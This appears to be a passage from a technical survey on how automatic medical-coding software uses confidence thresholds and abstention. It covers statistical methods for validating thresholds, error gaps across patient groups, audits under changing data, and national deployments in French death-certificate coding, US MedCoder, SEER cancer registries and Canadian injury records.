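Suppose an office tests 20 thresholds, and the true error rate is slightly above 2 percent at every one. Each has an almost 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64 percent of the time. Because the codes above 0.95 include all those above 0.99, the tests are not independent and the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5 percent. If any threshold passes, the office will use one with an error rate above 2 percent.

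Testing the candidate threshold on fresh records solves this, because the office tests only one threshold on them. But the office must also pay coders to label a second sample. Several methods let an office choose and validate a threshold with a single sample, but they require a stricter test.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the sample by confidence and first tries the middle score as the threshold. It calculates an upper limit for the error rate above that score. If the limit is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold next; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 records take ten steps, and the algorithm divides the permitted 5 percent risk of a false result equally among them. To support an error rate of at most 2 percent, an error-free sample must therefore contain 263 codes instead of the 149 that a single test would need.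 When a step fails, the search moves on to fewer codes, for which the limit is looser, so with a small sample it may never reach the target.

One test of the algorithm used photographs in ten categories and set a target error rate of 1 percent, to be met with 99.9 percent confidence. Using about 5,000 labeled photographs, the algorithm found a threshold at which the network classified 79 percent of new photographs and got 0.92 percent of those wrong.

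In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target. They calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly on target. In the table of 1,000 records, the p-value is 0.013 for a threshold of 0.99 and 0.15 for 0.95.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, so none passes, though 0.99 comes close. In fixed-sequence testing, the office instead decides on an order in advance, normally from the highest threshold down, tests each at the full 5 percent and stops at the first failure. Here 0.99 passes and 0.95 fails, so the office can use 0.99. No correction is necessary because a bad threshold can pass only if the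 first bad one in the order does, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

The first threshold tested needs enough codes above it. If there are only 100, even an error-free result gives a p-value of 0.13, and the procedure stops without approving any threshold. A larger sample also helps with the later steps. With 3,000 records and the same error rates, a threshold of 0.95 would also pass, and the software could code 60 percent of records instead of 40.

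Sometimes no threshold passes. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested a similar method on seven open language models, splitting the questions at random 100 times. On a test of common sense with a 5 percent error target, the method found a threshold for Qwen2.5-7B in every split, and the model answered 57 percent of questions. It never found one for Vicuna-7B. It found one for Vicuna-13B in 14 splits, and in those the average error rate on new questions was 5.5 percent, above the target. This does not by itself contradict the method's guarantee, which counts finding no threshold as a success. But when weak software rarely passes, a pass may be mostly luck.

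Their paper also shows how easily a program can lose the guarantee proved for its method. The proof divides the permitted risk by the number of thresholds, but the printed program does not. The text justifies this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure, yet the program continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes.

### Conformal prediction and risk control

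Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach guarantees to the output of any model. In its basic form, it produces a set of codes that contains the right one in, say, 90 percent of cases. An office can use these sets as Lin and colleagues do, assigning the code when a set contains only one and sending larger sets to a coder.

The sets can meet the target by listing more than one possible answer. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the sets contained the true outcome close to 90 percent of the time, but 72.7 percent of them listed both possible outcomes. An office should therefore check how often a set contains a single code and how often that code is right.

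*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to other kinds of error. Suppose a coder will choose from a list of suggested codes, and the office wants the list to omit, on average, at most 10 percent of a record's correct codes. The office has 999 labeled records. For each threshold, it calculates the share of correct codes missing from each record's list and adds up the shares. It then adds 1, the largest possible share for a new record, and divides by 1,000. The office uses the highest threshold at which the result is at most 10 percent, so the missing shares can add up to no more than 99.

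This works if the new record is "exchangeable" with the old ones, meaning that the 1,000 records were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new record is then no more likely than any other to be a bad one. The guarantee is an average over many samples, so a single office may do worse. In a test on images of intestinal polyps with a target of 10 percent, the average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10 percent. The two earlier methods give 95 percent confidence in the specific threshold an office chose, which is usually more useful.

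The rule also requires an error measure that never gets worse as the threshold rises. Selective risk can get worse. If one of ten automatic codes is wrong and a higher threshold removes a correct one, the error rate rises from 10 to 11 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by any amount for measures that can get worse in this way. An office can still use the rule to limit wrong automatic codes as a share of all records, including those the software leaves to coders, because raising the threshold never increases that share.

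Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a version for selective risk. It adds a margin that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves down the sorted list when one record is removed. For a target α below one half and n labeled records, the margin is:

2 × (1 − α) × K ÷ (n + 1)

K is the average, over possible samples, of the largest such move, counted in places on the list. With a target of 2 percent, 999 records and K = 5, the margin is about 1 percentage point, so the office could promise only an error rate of at most 3 percent. K is small if the software ranks its codes well, and large if the running error rate stays close to the target for much of the list.

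### A test on drug labels and X-ray reports

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, tested thresholds of this kind on a task close to coding. GPT-4.1 extracted drugs, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels, and a second language model checked 110,664 of these items against the text. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick also extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated.

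On the drug labels, 2.3 percent of the items were wrong, so with a single threshold and a target error rate of 5 percent, the software could accept all of them. But the errors were concentrated in a few sections. In the section on use in children, about a quarter of the items were wrong, and no threshold met the target. When each section had its own threshold, the software had to withhold 60 percent of the drug interactions and 42 percent of the contraindications, but none of the side effects.

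The X-ray reports were harder. With a target of 5 percent, both models had to withhold every finding. With a target of 10 percent, Llama withheld 20 percent of its findings and GPT-4.1 withheld 59 percent. The two were about equally good at the task, but GPT-4.1 had to withhold more because its scores didn't separate right findings from wrong ones as well. Both had to withhold every finding that the radiologist had described as uncertain. GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports, so a threshold set on one type of document would not have suited the other.

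On the half of the findings reserved for testing, 12.4 percent of GPT-4.1's accepted findings and 13.0 percent of Llama's were wrong, exceeding the 10 percent target. Shrestha and Kim describe their method as a guarantee, but it takes the lowest threshold at which the raw error rate meets the target, without allowing for chance or the number of thresholds tried. That probably explains at least part of the excess. They also randomly split the findings rather than the reports, so findings from one report could fall in both halves. The excess might be larger on entirely new reports.

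A guarantee for whole documents can reduce coverage much more than a guarantee for their parts. *CARE* (2026) applied conformal risk control to AI-written medical summaries. Rules that rejected whole summaries withheld 28 to 84 percent of them, including many that contained no invented statements. Flagging doubtful sentences controlled the same risk and marked only 8 to 24 percent of sentences.

### Uneven results across codes and patients

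A promise of "at most 2 percent wrong" covers all automatic codes together. It can hold even if 1 percent of common codes and 20 percent of a group of rare ones are wrong, as the section on children in the drug labels illustrates. Lin and colleagues, whose method sets a threshold for each category, found that on sleep recordings, a single threshold with a 10 percent target for the overall error rate left the error rates of individual sleep stages above 10 percent by an average of 17 percentage points. Separate thresholds reduced the average excess to 0.9 points.

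The same can happen to groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models abstained more, but the groups that started with the lowest accuracy gained less or became less accurate. On a test of reasoning about sentence pairs, withholding half the answers raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent for the second-worst group, but only from 65 to 75 percent for the worst. On a test with celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

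In their X-ray example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube yet, possibly because nobody has diagnosed them. Since the model assigns high confidence to these errors, a higher threshold keeps them and removes low-confidence answers, some of which are right. Coding software that treats every mention of breast cancer as a current tumor could make the same kind of high-confidence error on the records of cancer survivors.

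Later work mostly agrees. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen gaps because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small subgroups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a model that predicted people's incomes and abstained when uncertain. Its false-negative rates for white men and Black women differed by 40 percentage points. When the model also withheld predictions that looked unfair, the largest gap fell to 20 points.

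The effect is not universal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined software that predicts pupils' answers to mathematics questions. When the software abstained on 20 percent of cases overall, it abstained on 19 to 22 percent for every gender group. It abstained on 15 to 18 percent for younger pupils and 22 to 29 percent for older ones, probably because the older pupils had harder questions.

An office can check for such gaps by reporting coverage and error rates separately for each hospital, age group or type of code. It can also set a threshold for each group, but every group then needs its own labeled sample. To show that the error rate is at most 2 percent in each of 20 groups, the office needs at least 2,980 labeled codes in total, even if none is wrong and it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false result in each group. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate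 for all groups before any abstention, abstaining helped every group. Their method requires knowing during training which group each case belongs to.

### When new records differ from the old

All these guarantees assume that new records resemble the labeled sample. Even the refinement in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026) requires the records to be exchangeable. Hospital records often violate this assumption. A new clinic may join the group with doctors who use different abbreviations, or a hospital may introduce a note template that lists family history next to the patient's own diagnoses. The official codes and guidelines also change every year, so last year's right answer may now be wrong.

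Suppose a clinic supplies a tenth of the records, and 15 percent of the automatic codes for its patients are wrong, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. The overall error rate rises from 1 to 2.4 percent. If the software gives the wrong codes high scores, it won't abstain more often, and the office will see no change on its screens.

### A cancer classifier moves from Seattle to Kentucky

The Kentucky Cancer Registry went through such a change when it adopted software from another state. Laboratories send it pathology reports, and a program called OncoID classifies them by whether they mention a cancer or other condition that the registry must record. Staff read the reports marked as reportable, and nobody normally reads the rest, so a false negative does far more harm than a false positive, as in other case-finding.

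The first version of OncoID was trained on reports from Seattle, where its accuracy was 98.6 percent, but in Kentucky it sent staff far too many irrelevant reports. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, therefore trained a new version from scratch on Kentucky reports, using a collection of 1.38 million. They compared the two versions on 418,166 other reports, chosen to resemble what the registry receives. The Seattle version had already discarded about half of them.

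| | Trained in Seattle | Trained in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable reports missed (false negatives) | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Other reports sent to staff (false positives) | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| F1 | 0.860 | 0.922 |

The comparison is not entirely independent, because the Seattle version or an older filter had selected the reports from which the Kentucky version learned.

Hands and colleagues trained three versions of their model with different weights on the two classes of reports. From the versions with a false-positive rate below 10 percent, they picked the one with the fewest false negatives. They did not choose a cut-off on the confidence score.

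| Weights in training | False negatives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.971 |
| 15 to 1 (chosen) | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0.922 |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.901 |

The version with the best F1 would have missed eight times as many reportable reports as the chosen one. The researchers chose the version using the same reports they used for the published results, which normally makes results look too good. With three options and over 400,000 reports, the effect should be negligible.

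The labels were a bigger problem. A single specialist had sorted the reports quickly and kept anything that might be reportable. To check the labels, two other specialists independently read 600 reports, half of them labeled reportable, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 62 of the 300 reports labeled reportable were not, and that one of the other 300 was reportable. These corrections lowered the share of reportable reports in the sample from 50 to 40 percent.

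The Kentucky version had classified 61 of those 62 reports as reportable, presumably because it had learned the first specialist's caution, so comparing its output with the original labels would have revealed only one of the 62 errors. If the same share of labels is wrong throughout the test data, the true false-positive rate is about 19 percent rather than 9.7 percent. The Seattle version's rate would probably rise too.

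The false negatives may be fewer than they appear. Hands and colleagues read 30 of the 478 and found nothing reportable in 26. The other four involved rare conditions. Among reports linked to known cases, the share missed was 0.01 percent for breast cancer and 0.05 percent for lung cancer. The share was highest for rare sites such as the tongue and gums.

But the count may leave out some missed cases. The audit included 243 reports that the Seattle version had discarded and that no person had read before. None was reportable, so the formula above gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the share of such reports that are reportable. The test data contained roughly 209,000 such reports, so the audit is consistent with up to about 2,500 of them being reportable.

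The study also recorded an unintended change in the model's input. The registry extracts the text of each report from an electronic message, and both the extraction software and the laboratories' messages had changed over time. When the researchers reran the unchanged Seattle version on reports it had discarded, it marked 1.8 percent of them as reportable.

### Audits and rules for suspending a threshold

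Coders normally see only the records that the software withholds, so the office learns the right codes for those but not for the ones the software coded itself. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the people it accepts, and warns against judging the whole population by them. A coding office likewise should not judge its automatic codes by the doubtful records that coders see. It needs coders to check a random sample of automatic codes, including those with the highest scores.

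The auditor should code each record without seeing the software's answer, and the audit has to be more accurate than the software. If 1 percent of automatic codes are wrong and the auditor is wrong 3 percent of the time, the two will disagree on about 4 percent of codes, so the office can't show that it meets a 2 percent target. A second auditor can settle the disagreements, but that still misses errors that the software and the first auditor share. Two people should therefore independently code at least part of the sample, as they did in Kentucky.

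A monthly audit can be fairly small if it only needs to catch large changes. Suppose the office checks 100 automatic codes a month and suspends the threshold if it finds four or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 1 percent, the audit raises a false alarm in about 2 percent of months. If the rate jumps to 5 percent, the audit catches it in the first month 74 percent of the time and within two months 93 percent of the time. A rise to 2 percent triggers the alarm in only 14 percent of months, so the office should also add up the results over a longer period. A random sample of 100 will include very few codes from new clinics, rare codes or small groups of patients, so the office should take extra samples from these and weight the results to account for the extra sampling.

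Audits may be too slow to catch some changes promptly. Every day, without any labels, the office can track the share of records that the software codes, the spread of its confidence scores and the frequency of each code. A sudden change in these figures is a reason to investigate, but stable figures are weak evidence that the coding is still accurate, because confident errors may leave them unchanged.

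The office should decide in advance what will suspend a threshold. It can suspend the threshold for the affected records when there is a known change, such as a new clinic, a new note template, a software update or the yearly code revision, before any errors occur. Coders then review those records until a fresh sample passes the test. New codes can start with no automatic coding. If an audit finds a problem, the office can raise the threshold immediately, but it needs new records to show that the higher threshold works, because it chose that threshold in response to the old records.

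Repeating a test creates the same problem as trying many thresholds. If software just over the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, and the office tests it monthly, it has a 46 percent chance of passing at least once in a year. After a failure, the office should therefore change the threshold or the software before testing again, and count every attempt when calculating how much proof it needs.

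## Death certificates and cancer registries: abstention in national use

A statistics office mainly needs one code from each death certificate, the underlying cause, and a cancer registry needs a few fields for each tumor. Software that can abstain has handled both tasks at national scale. France used such software when almost nobody was available to review the doubtful cases. US cancer registries set a required accuracy first and left most reports to their staff.

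### France: neural networks for the certificates that rules reject

CépiDc, the French center that codes causes of death, normally uses a rule-based program called Iris/MUSE, and a team of coders handles the certificates that the program rejects. The program rejected 38 percent of the certificates for deaths in 2018 and 2019, and the center did not have the staff to code them. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining a deep-learning-based approach...* that the center used neural networks for most of these. The rules coded 62 percent of all certificates, neural networks coded 34 percent and people coded 3 percent.

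Like translation software, the networks convert the text on each line of the certificate into a sequence of ICD-10 codes in the same order, ending with the underlying cause. They also use the person's sex and age group, the year of death and, in the newer of two versions, the manner of death and the type of form. A certificate that lists cardiorespiratory arrest, pleural effusion, lung metastases and breast cancer becomes R09.2, J90, C78.0 and C50.9, with breast cancer as the underlying cause. The newer network was trained on 5.3 million coded certificates.

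Each of the two networks proposes an underlying cause directly, and applying Iris/MUSE to its sequence of codes can give a different one. A third network chooses among the resulting proposals, up to four in all. It can also reject them all, though it rarely did; none was right for 6 percent of its training certificates. CépiDc did not treat a rejection as an abstention and still gave the certificate a code, usually the one that Iris/MUSE derived from the newer network's output.

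### Choosing which certificates people coded

CépiDc used a separate confidence score to decide which certificates to send to its coders. The score estimates the chance that the network's underlying cause matches the one the coding team would have chosen. Zambetta and colleagues fitted it by linear regression on certificates from 2016 and 2017, for which they had both codes. Its inputs are the predicted category of cause, the network's highest probability, the gap between its top two probabilities, the length and complexity of the text, the agreement between different models, and the person's sex and age. The predicted category was by far the most informative input, but all the inputs together explained only about 20 percent of the variation in whether the codes matched.

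Even this rough score was useful. On other certificates from the same two years, the predicted code matched the coders' in 82 percent of cases. If people had coded the quarter with the lowest scores and made no mistakes, agreement would have risen to 91 percent, so that quarter contained half the errors. Had the certificates been chosen at random, people would have had to code about half of them to get the same result. Among the three-quarters left to the software, 12 percent of the codes would still have been wrong.

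The center wanted a precision of at least 90 percent in each of the 86 categories on a European list of causes of death, and 92.5 percent if the coders had time. Twelve categories fell short, including viral hepatitis, blood diseases and accidental poisoning. For viral hepatitis, coders had to take over the 101 certificates with the lowest scores to reach 90 percent, and another 76 to reach 92.5 percent. They finished all the work for the 90 percent target, but the additional work for the 92.5 percent target was only 64 percent complete for 2018 and 82 percent complete for 2019.

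The targets are less strict than they look, because they cover all the certificates in a category, and the calculation assumes that those coded by rules or by hand are right. If these make up a share *a* of the category, the networks' own codes need a precision of only:

(target − a) ÷ (1 − a)

In a category where *a* is 60 percent, the networks can be wrong a quarter of the time and the category will still meet a 90 percent target. Where *a* is 90 percent, the category meets the target even if the networks are always wrong.

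Low confidence was also only one of several reasons to send a certificate to a person.

| Why people coded the certificate | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Person belonged to a research panel | 9,892 | 9,705 |
| HIV/AIDS, maternal death or death of a child | 3,272 | 3,171 |
| Low confidence in a weak category | 4,833 | 5,559 |
| Possible missed homicide, tuberculosis or drug dependence | 357 | 393 |

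More than half of the certificates given to the coders came from the research panel, a sample of 4 percent of the population chosen by birthday. Zambetta and colleagues estimate that, compared with coding a random certificate, coding a low-confidence one improved accuracy 2.4 times as much and coding a death of special public health interest 1.6 times as much. Coding the panel was therefore a poor way to use the coders' time to improve the national figures, though researchers who follow the panel needed reliable codes.

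The last row of the table covers a small case-finding exercise. A coder read the certificate if the chosen code was not homicide but either one of the models had proposed homicide or the certificate gave it as the manner of death.

### What 93.4 percent agreement means

Zambetta and colleagues estimate that the final data match a traditional campaign on the exact underlying cause for 93.4 percent of deaths. Nobody had coded the rejected certificates of 2018 and 2019 in the traditional way, so they used 797,651 certificates from 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021 as a stand-in. The rules had coded 58 percent of these, which count as matches by definition because a traditional campaign would have used the same codes. For the other 42 percent, which people would traditionally have coded, the codes matched in 84.1 percent of cases. Weighted by these shares, the two match rates average about 93 percent.

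The 84.1 percent includes some certificates that people coded, which the calculation again assumes were coded correctly. Without them the match falls to roughly 83 percent, so about one in six of the networks' codes, or about 6 percent of all deaths, differs from what a coder would have chosen. Some of these differences may be the coders' errors. For example, the official count of viral hepatitis deaths for 2017 was too high. None of these figures include errors in the rules.

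The mismatches were concentrated in certain causes. Precision reached 90 percent in every category except viral hepatitis, deaths of undetermined intent and "other external causes". A precision target limits the number of deaths wrongly assigned to a category, but not the number wrongly left out of it. Compared with traditional coding, the counts are probably 7 percent too low for blood diseases, 8 percent too low for accidental poisoning and 37 percent too low for other external causes. CépiDc published a list of the affected categories and advised against interpreting any trend in other external causes. With only the overall figure of 93.4 percent, users of the statistics would not know which figures are weak.

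The center had released provisional figures in December 2022, before any of this hand-coding. By the same kind of estimate, excluding COVID-19, the match was 91.4 percent for the provisional data and 93.2 percent for the final data. Hand-coding accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the improvement and better software for 0.6.

Whether the networks' codes were good enough depends on the alternative. Without them, more than a third of French deaths in those years would have had no coded cause, and the national statistics would have been nearly useless. Under the earlier cost formula, a blank carried a very large penalty and only a fixed number of reviews were available, so a low threshold made sense. A country with enough coders would have less reason to accept one wrong code in six. Zambetta and colleagues planned more hand-coding for the deaths of 2021.

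### MedCoder: US death certificates

In the United States, NCHS codes death certificates with a system called MedCoder. The system went into production on June 6, 2022, and codes all deaths from 2022 onward, according to NCHS's *MedCoder*. Rules first deal with spelling and variant terms. A machine learning model, trained on several years of coded certificates, then assigns ICD-10 codes to the most frequent causes. Further rules put these codes into their final form, and ACME, a rule-based program from the previous system, selects the underlying cause.

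MedCoder raised the share of certificates coded automatically from 70–75 percent to over 85 percent. It rejects certificates with complex or often miscoded causes, which people then code. The French rule for maternal deaths and HIV/AIDS also sends certificates to human coders based on the type of cause.

NCHS's description of the system gives no accuracy figure, so the higher coverage is hard to judge. The additional certificates may be easy ones that the old program rejected for trivial reasons, such as a misspelled disease. Coding those automatically saves work at little risk, but the additional certificates may also include harder ones. ACME offers limited protection against the model's mistakes because it works from the codes it receives. If the model miscodes a disease, ACME may apply its rules correctly and still select the wrong underlying cause.

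### Cancer registries and the 97 percent target

SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) is a National Cancer Institute (NCI) program whose registries cover about 48 percent of the US population and record more than 850,000 new cancers a year. NCI and the Department of Energy jointly run MOSSAIC, a project to code the registries' pathology reports. The department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) develops much of the software, including the program that Kentucky retrained to pick out reportable reports. Another ORNL program, OncoIE, assigns codes for the tumor's site, subsite, histology (cell type), laterality (which side of the body) and behavior (for example, whether it is invasive).

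The National Cancer Institute (NCI) requires an accuracy of 97 percent, roughly what human registrars achieve. An early version of the software had a target of 95 percent. *Why I'm not Answering* (2020) found that abstaining on 25 to 45 percent of reports reduced the error rate by a factor of two to five. Many of the mistakes about where the cancer had started came from reports that mentioned metastases, lymph nodes or several cancer sites.

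Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) found in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* that meeting the higher target requires much more abstention. They used 1.04 million reports coded by registrars and a network that learned "abstain" as an additional answer for each field.

| Field | Possible codes | Accuracy without abstention | Reports withheld to reach 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
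| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 17.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Laterality | 7 | 91.7% | 21.5% |
| Behavior | 4 | 98.0% | 0.3% |
| All five together | – | 52.2% | 87.3% |

The software could code all five fields for only 13 percent of reports. It coded histology for 40 percent of ductal carcinomas of the breast, the most common type, but only 12 percent of adenocarcinomas of the lung.

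The system never assigned the code for breast cancers that are partly ductal and partly lobular. It withheld 94 percent of the reports on these tumors from automatic coding and gave the other 6 percent the wrong code, so the accuracy of its automatic codes for this cancer was zero. These errors were too few to bring the overall accuracy below 97 percent.

Some of these apparent errors came from the reference standard. Registrars code a tumor from all the available records, while the software reads one pathology report. In one example, the software coded an invasive ductal carcinoma, as the report described, but the registrar coded the mixed type, possibly based on another document. Lung cancers raise a similar problem because "non-small cell carcinoma" is a general term that includes adenocarcinoma. Under SEER's rules, registrars use the specific type if, for instance, a physician has confirmed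 it clinically, which the pathology report may not mention. Better models would still have to abstain on such reports because the information is missing.

A narrower task needs far less abstention. In *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports*, Yoon, Peluso and colleagues (2022) classified childhood cancers using a special list with far fewer codes. With a threshold of 0.9 on the highest probability, the software withheld 14.8 percent of cases and had a micro-F1 of 0.987 on the rest. Accuracy remained low for a few codes, including Kaposi sarcoma and unspecified lymphomas.

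### A threshold compared with a network trained to abstain

In *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary network with a threshold could replace the one trained to abstain. They trained the models on 1.86 million reports from Louisiana, Kentucky, Utah, New Jersey and Seattle. They set the thresholds on another 398,266 reports and tested them on 371,820 more recent ones, which is close to how a registry would apply them to new reports.

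They tried four confidence scores: the highest probability, the gap between the top two, the highest probability divided by the entropy, and a score based on Bayes' theorem. The last one uses past data on how often right and wrong codes get a given probability. Suppose 80 percent of codes are right, and a probability near 0.9 is four times as common among right codes as among wrong ones. The chance that a code with this probability is right is then:

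(0.8 × 4) ÷ (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.94

All four scores met the 97 percent target on the recent reports. The gap score generally required the fewest abstentions, although it had done worse than both the highest probability and entropy on the hospital records that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested. The software kept 31.1 percent of reports for histology and 40.3 percent for subsite.

Peluso and colleagues then compared the scores with the network trained to abstain, after adjusting the thresholds to the accuracy that this network had reached on the validation reports. These are the results for subsite on the recent reports, using the entropy-based score, which did best on this field:

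| | Threshold on the score | Network trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Reports coded | 138,949 (37.4%) | 134,152 (36.1%) |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Subsites among the coded reports | 132 of 312 | 108 of 312 |

The threshold gained only 1.3 percentage points of coverage, or about 4,800 reports. Its main practical advantage is that a registry can change the accuracy target without retraining the network. It also kept more of the rare subsites, but 180 of the 312 still had no automatic codes. Tumors at those subsites enter the data only when a person codes them. If a registry's staff fell behind and researchers used only the automatic codes, these cancers would seem to have disappeared.

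Peluso and colleagues also tried the methods on reports from California and New Mexico, which had contributed no training data. The results were harder to interpret, but the best score that still reached 97 percent withheld fewer reports than the network trained to abstain.

### How a report gets its codes in practice

The registries' shared data system turns the software's confidence into six yes-or-no flags for each report. SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the user manual, explains the rules:

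- One flag covers the whole report. If it is positive, accuracy is above 97 percent for each field and for all fields combined, and the system codes the report.
- The other five flags cover single fields. If the first flag is negative but site, histology, behavior and laterality all pass, the system still codes the report.
- If any of these four fields fails, a person codes the report.

The field-by-field route is probably less accurate. If each of four fields is right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right in only 89 percent of reports. The manual states that confidence is lower for this route, and the system sends a random sample of these reports to staff for a quality check. SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023), a set of workshop slides, gives the sample size as 10 percent.

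In both documents, this check applies only to reports that took the field-by-field route. If registries do not sample the other reports elsewhere, they cannot measure how accurate their most confident codes are on current reports. Staff may still notice some errors, because a reportable pathology report normally leads the registry to expect a fuller case summary from the hospital, and the two may disagree.

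The system sometimes assigns a less detailed code instead of abstaining. If it has high confidence in the site but not the subsite, it usually adds a 9, which normally means "unspecified". The breast cancer from the first example, C50.4, would become C50.9, which is as ambiguous as the code for unspecified heart failure. For seven sites, including the liver, the system sends the report to a person instead. Registries can also require staff to review every report with certain combinations of site and histology.

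A person who codes a withheld report sees its text with keywords highlighted and up to three suggestions for each field. The manual warns that the scores next to the suggestions only rank them and are not probabilities, and that all the suggestions may be wrong.

### How much of the registries' work the software does

In March 2024, NCI said that 23 to 27 percent of reports were coded automatically, with more than 98 percent accuracy across all fields. It aimed to code 50 percent automatically by the end of that year. That September, *AI in Medicine* (Hanson 2024), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, gave the share as about 32 percent on one slide and repeated the older range on another. In late 2025 the share was about 30 percent, well short of the goal.

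It is not clear what total these percentages refer to. Hanson equates 32 percent with about 270,000 reports, which implies a total of roughly 850,000. That is close to the number of new cancers SEER records in a year, but Peluso and colleagues mention more than 3 million reports a year in 13 registries alone. Many of those reports may not be reportable, and one tumor can have several reports. The software's share of all incoming reports could therefore be well below 30 percent.

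NCI estimates that automatic coding saves about 14,000 hours of work a year, or about seven full-time jobs across all the registries. That is a little under four minutes for each of the roughly 230,000 reports coded at the time. The saving per report is small because a trained person can code a typical report quickly.

The registries may gain more from speed. ORNL reports that the time between a cancer diagnosis and the processing of the pathology report fell from 22 to 14 months, and attributes much of the drop to OncoIE, though it does not separate the software's effect from that of other changes. The next goal is two months. Staff still handle about 70 percent of reports, so their backlog will largely determine whether the registries can reach that goal.

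The entry *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project* in the US health department's inventory of AI systems classifies the project as affecting neither rights nor safety. This is reasonable because the software's codes are used for statistics, not for treating patients. Wrong codes could still mislead researchers who use the data to study treatments.

### When the withheld reports differ from the rest

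Another MOSSAIC program, still in testing in September 2024, classifies pathology reports by whether the cancer has spread. Hanson's figures for it illustrate why registries need people to code the withheld reports. With a threshold of 0.955, average precision rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and the program withheld 27 percent of reports, though at very different rates for the three kinds of report.

| Registrar's label | Reports | Share withheld | Reports left (approximate) |
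|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer has spread | 14,959 | 48% | 7,700 |
| Cancer has not spread | 43,286 | 18% | 35,500 |
| Unknown | 2,226 | 69% | 700 |

The last column applies the average rates to the full set of reports. Cancer that has spread is described in 25 percent of all reports, but in only about 18 percent of those left after abstention. A researcher who used only the automatic codes would underestimate this share by more than a quarter, even if every code were right. Raising the threshold to improve precision would probably increase the underestimate.

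### Injury records in Canada

Canada has begun to use similar software for injuries. Its national program collects descriptions of accidents and poisonings from emergency departments, and coding used to lag by about two years. Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, trained a small neural network to code 18 variables from these descriptions. On seven years of data, with missing codes excluded, its accuracy was 99 percent for whether the injury was intentional, 79 percent for the direct cause, which has 861 possible codes, and 33 percent for the last of five contributing factors.

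One or a few codes cover more than 90 percent of cases for that variable, which makes the 99 percent less impressive. The human coding was also inconsistent, with some coders treating the entrance of a building as indoors and others as outdoors.

Mukhi and colleagues' system can flag low-confidence cases for manual review and select coded cases at random for a quality check. It also flags some high-confidence cases to show hospital staff what a useful description looks like. Clearer descriptions would make fewer cases doubtful in the first place, which no threshold can do. Mukhi and colleagues give no threshold or coverage and describe the system as a preliminary stage.

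### The four systems compared

| System | Target | Coded automatically | Who codes the rest | Checks on automatic codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, deaths of 2018–2019 | 90%, then 92.5% precision in each category of cause | 96% (62% by rules, 34% by networks) | CépiDc's coders | Estimate from other years; search for missed homicides, tuberculosis and drug dependence |
| MedCoder, US deaths | Not given | Over 85% | Human coders | Not given, apart from the separate checks on maternal deaths |
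| SEER, US cancer pathology | 97% for each field and for all fields combined | About 30% | Registry staff, with up to three suggestions per field | Random sample of reports that passed only field by field (10% in 2023) |
| Canada, injuries | Not given | Not given | Program staff | Random sample, at a rate the program chooses |

The difference in coverage between France and SEER reflects staffing more than the quality of their software. Without abstention, the French networks matched the coders' underlying cause on about 82 percent of the certificates that the rules had rejected, and the US network got histology right on 79 percent of reports. SEER could require 97 percent accuracy because its registries had staff to code the reports on which the network abstained. In France, CépiDc had enough staff to code 3 percent of its certificates, and that limit, more than any accuracy target, determined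 how often its software could abstain.

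## Hospital records and billing: what confidence levels have delivered

Few results on confidence thresholds for hospital records have been published, and most come from small tests or from people who sell the software. The earliest results came from a much easier task, coding the short diagnoses that doctors enter in a record, such as "acute gastritis".

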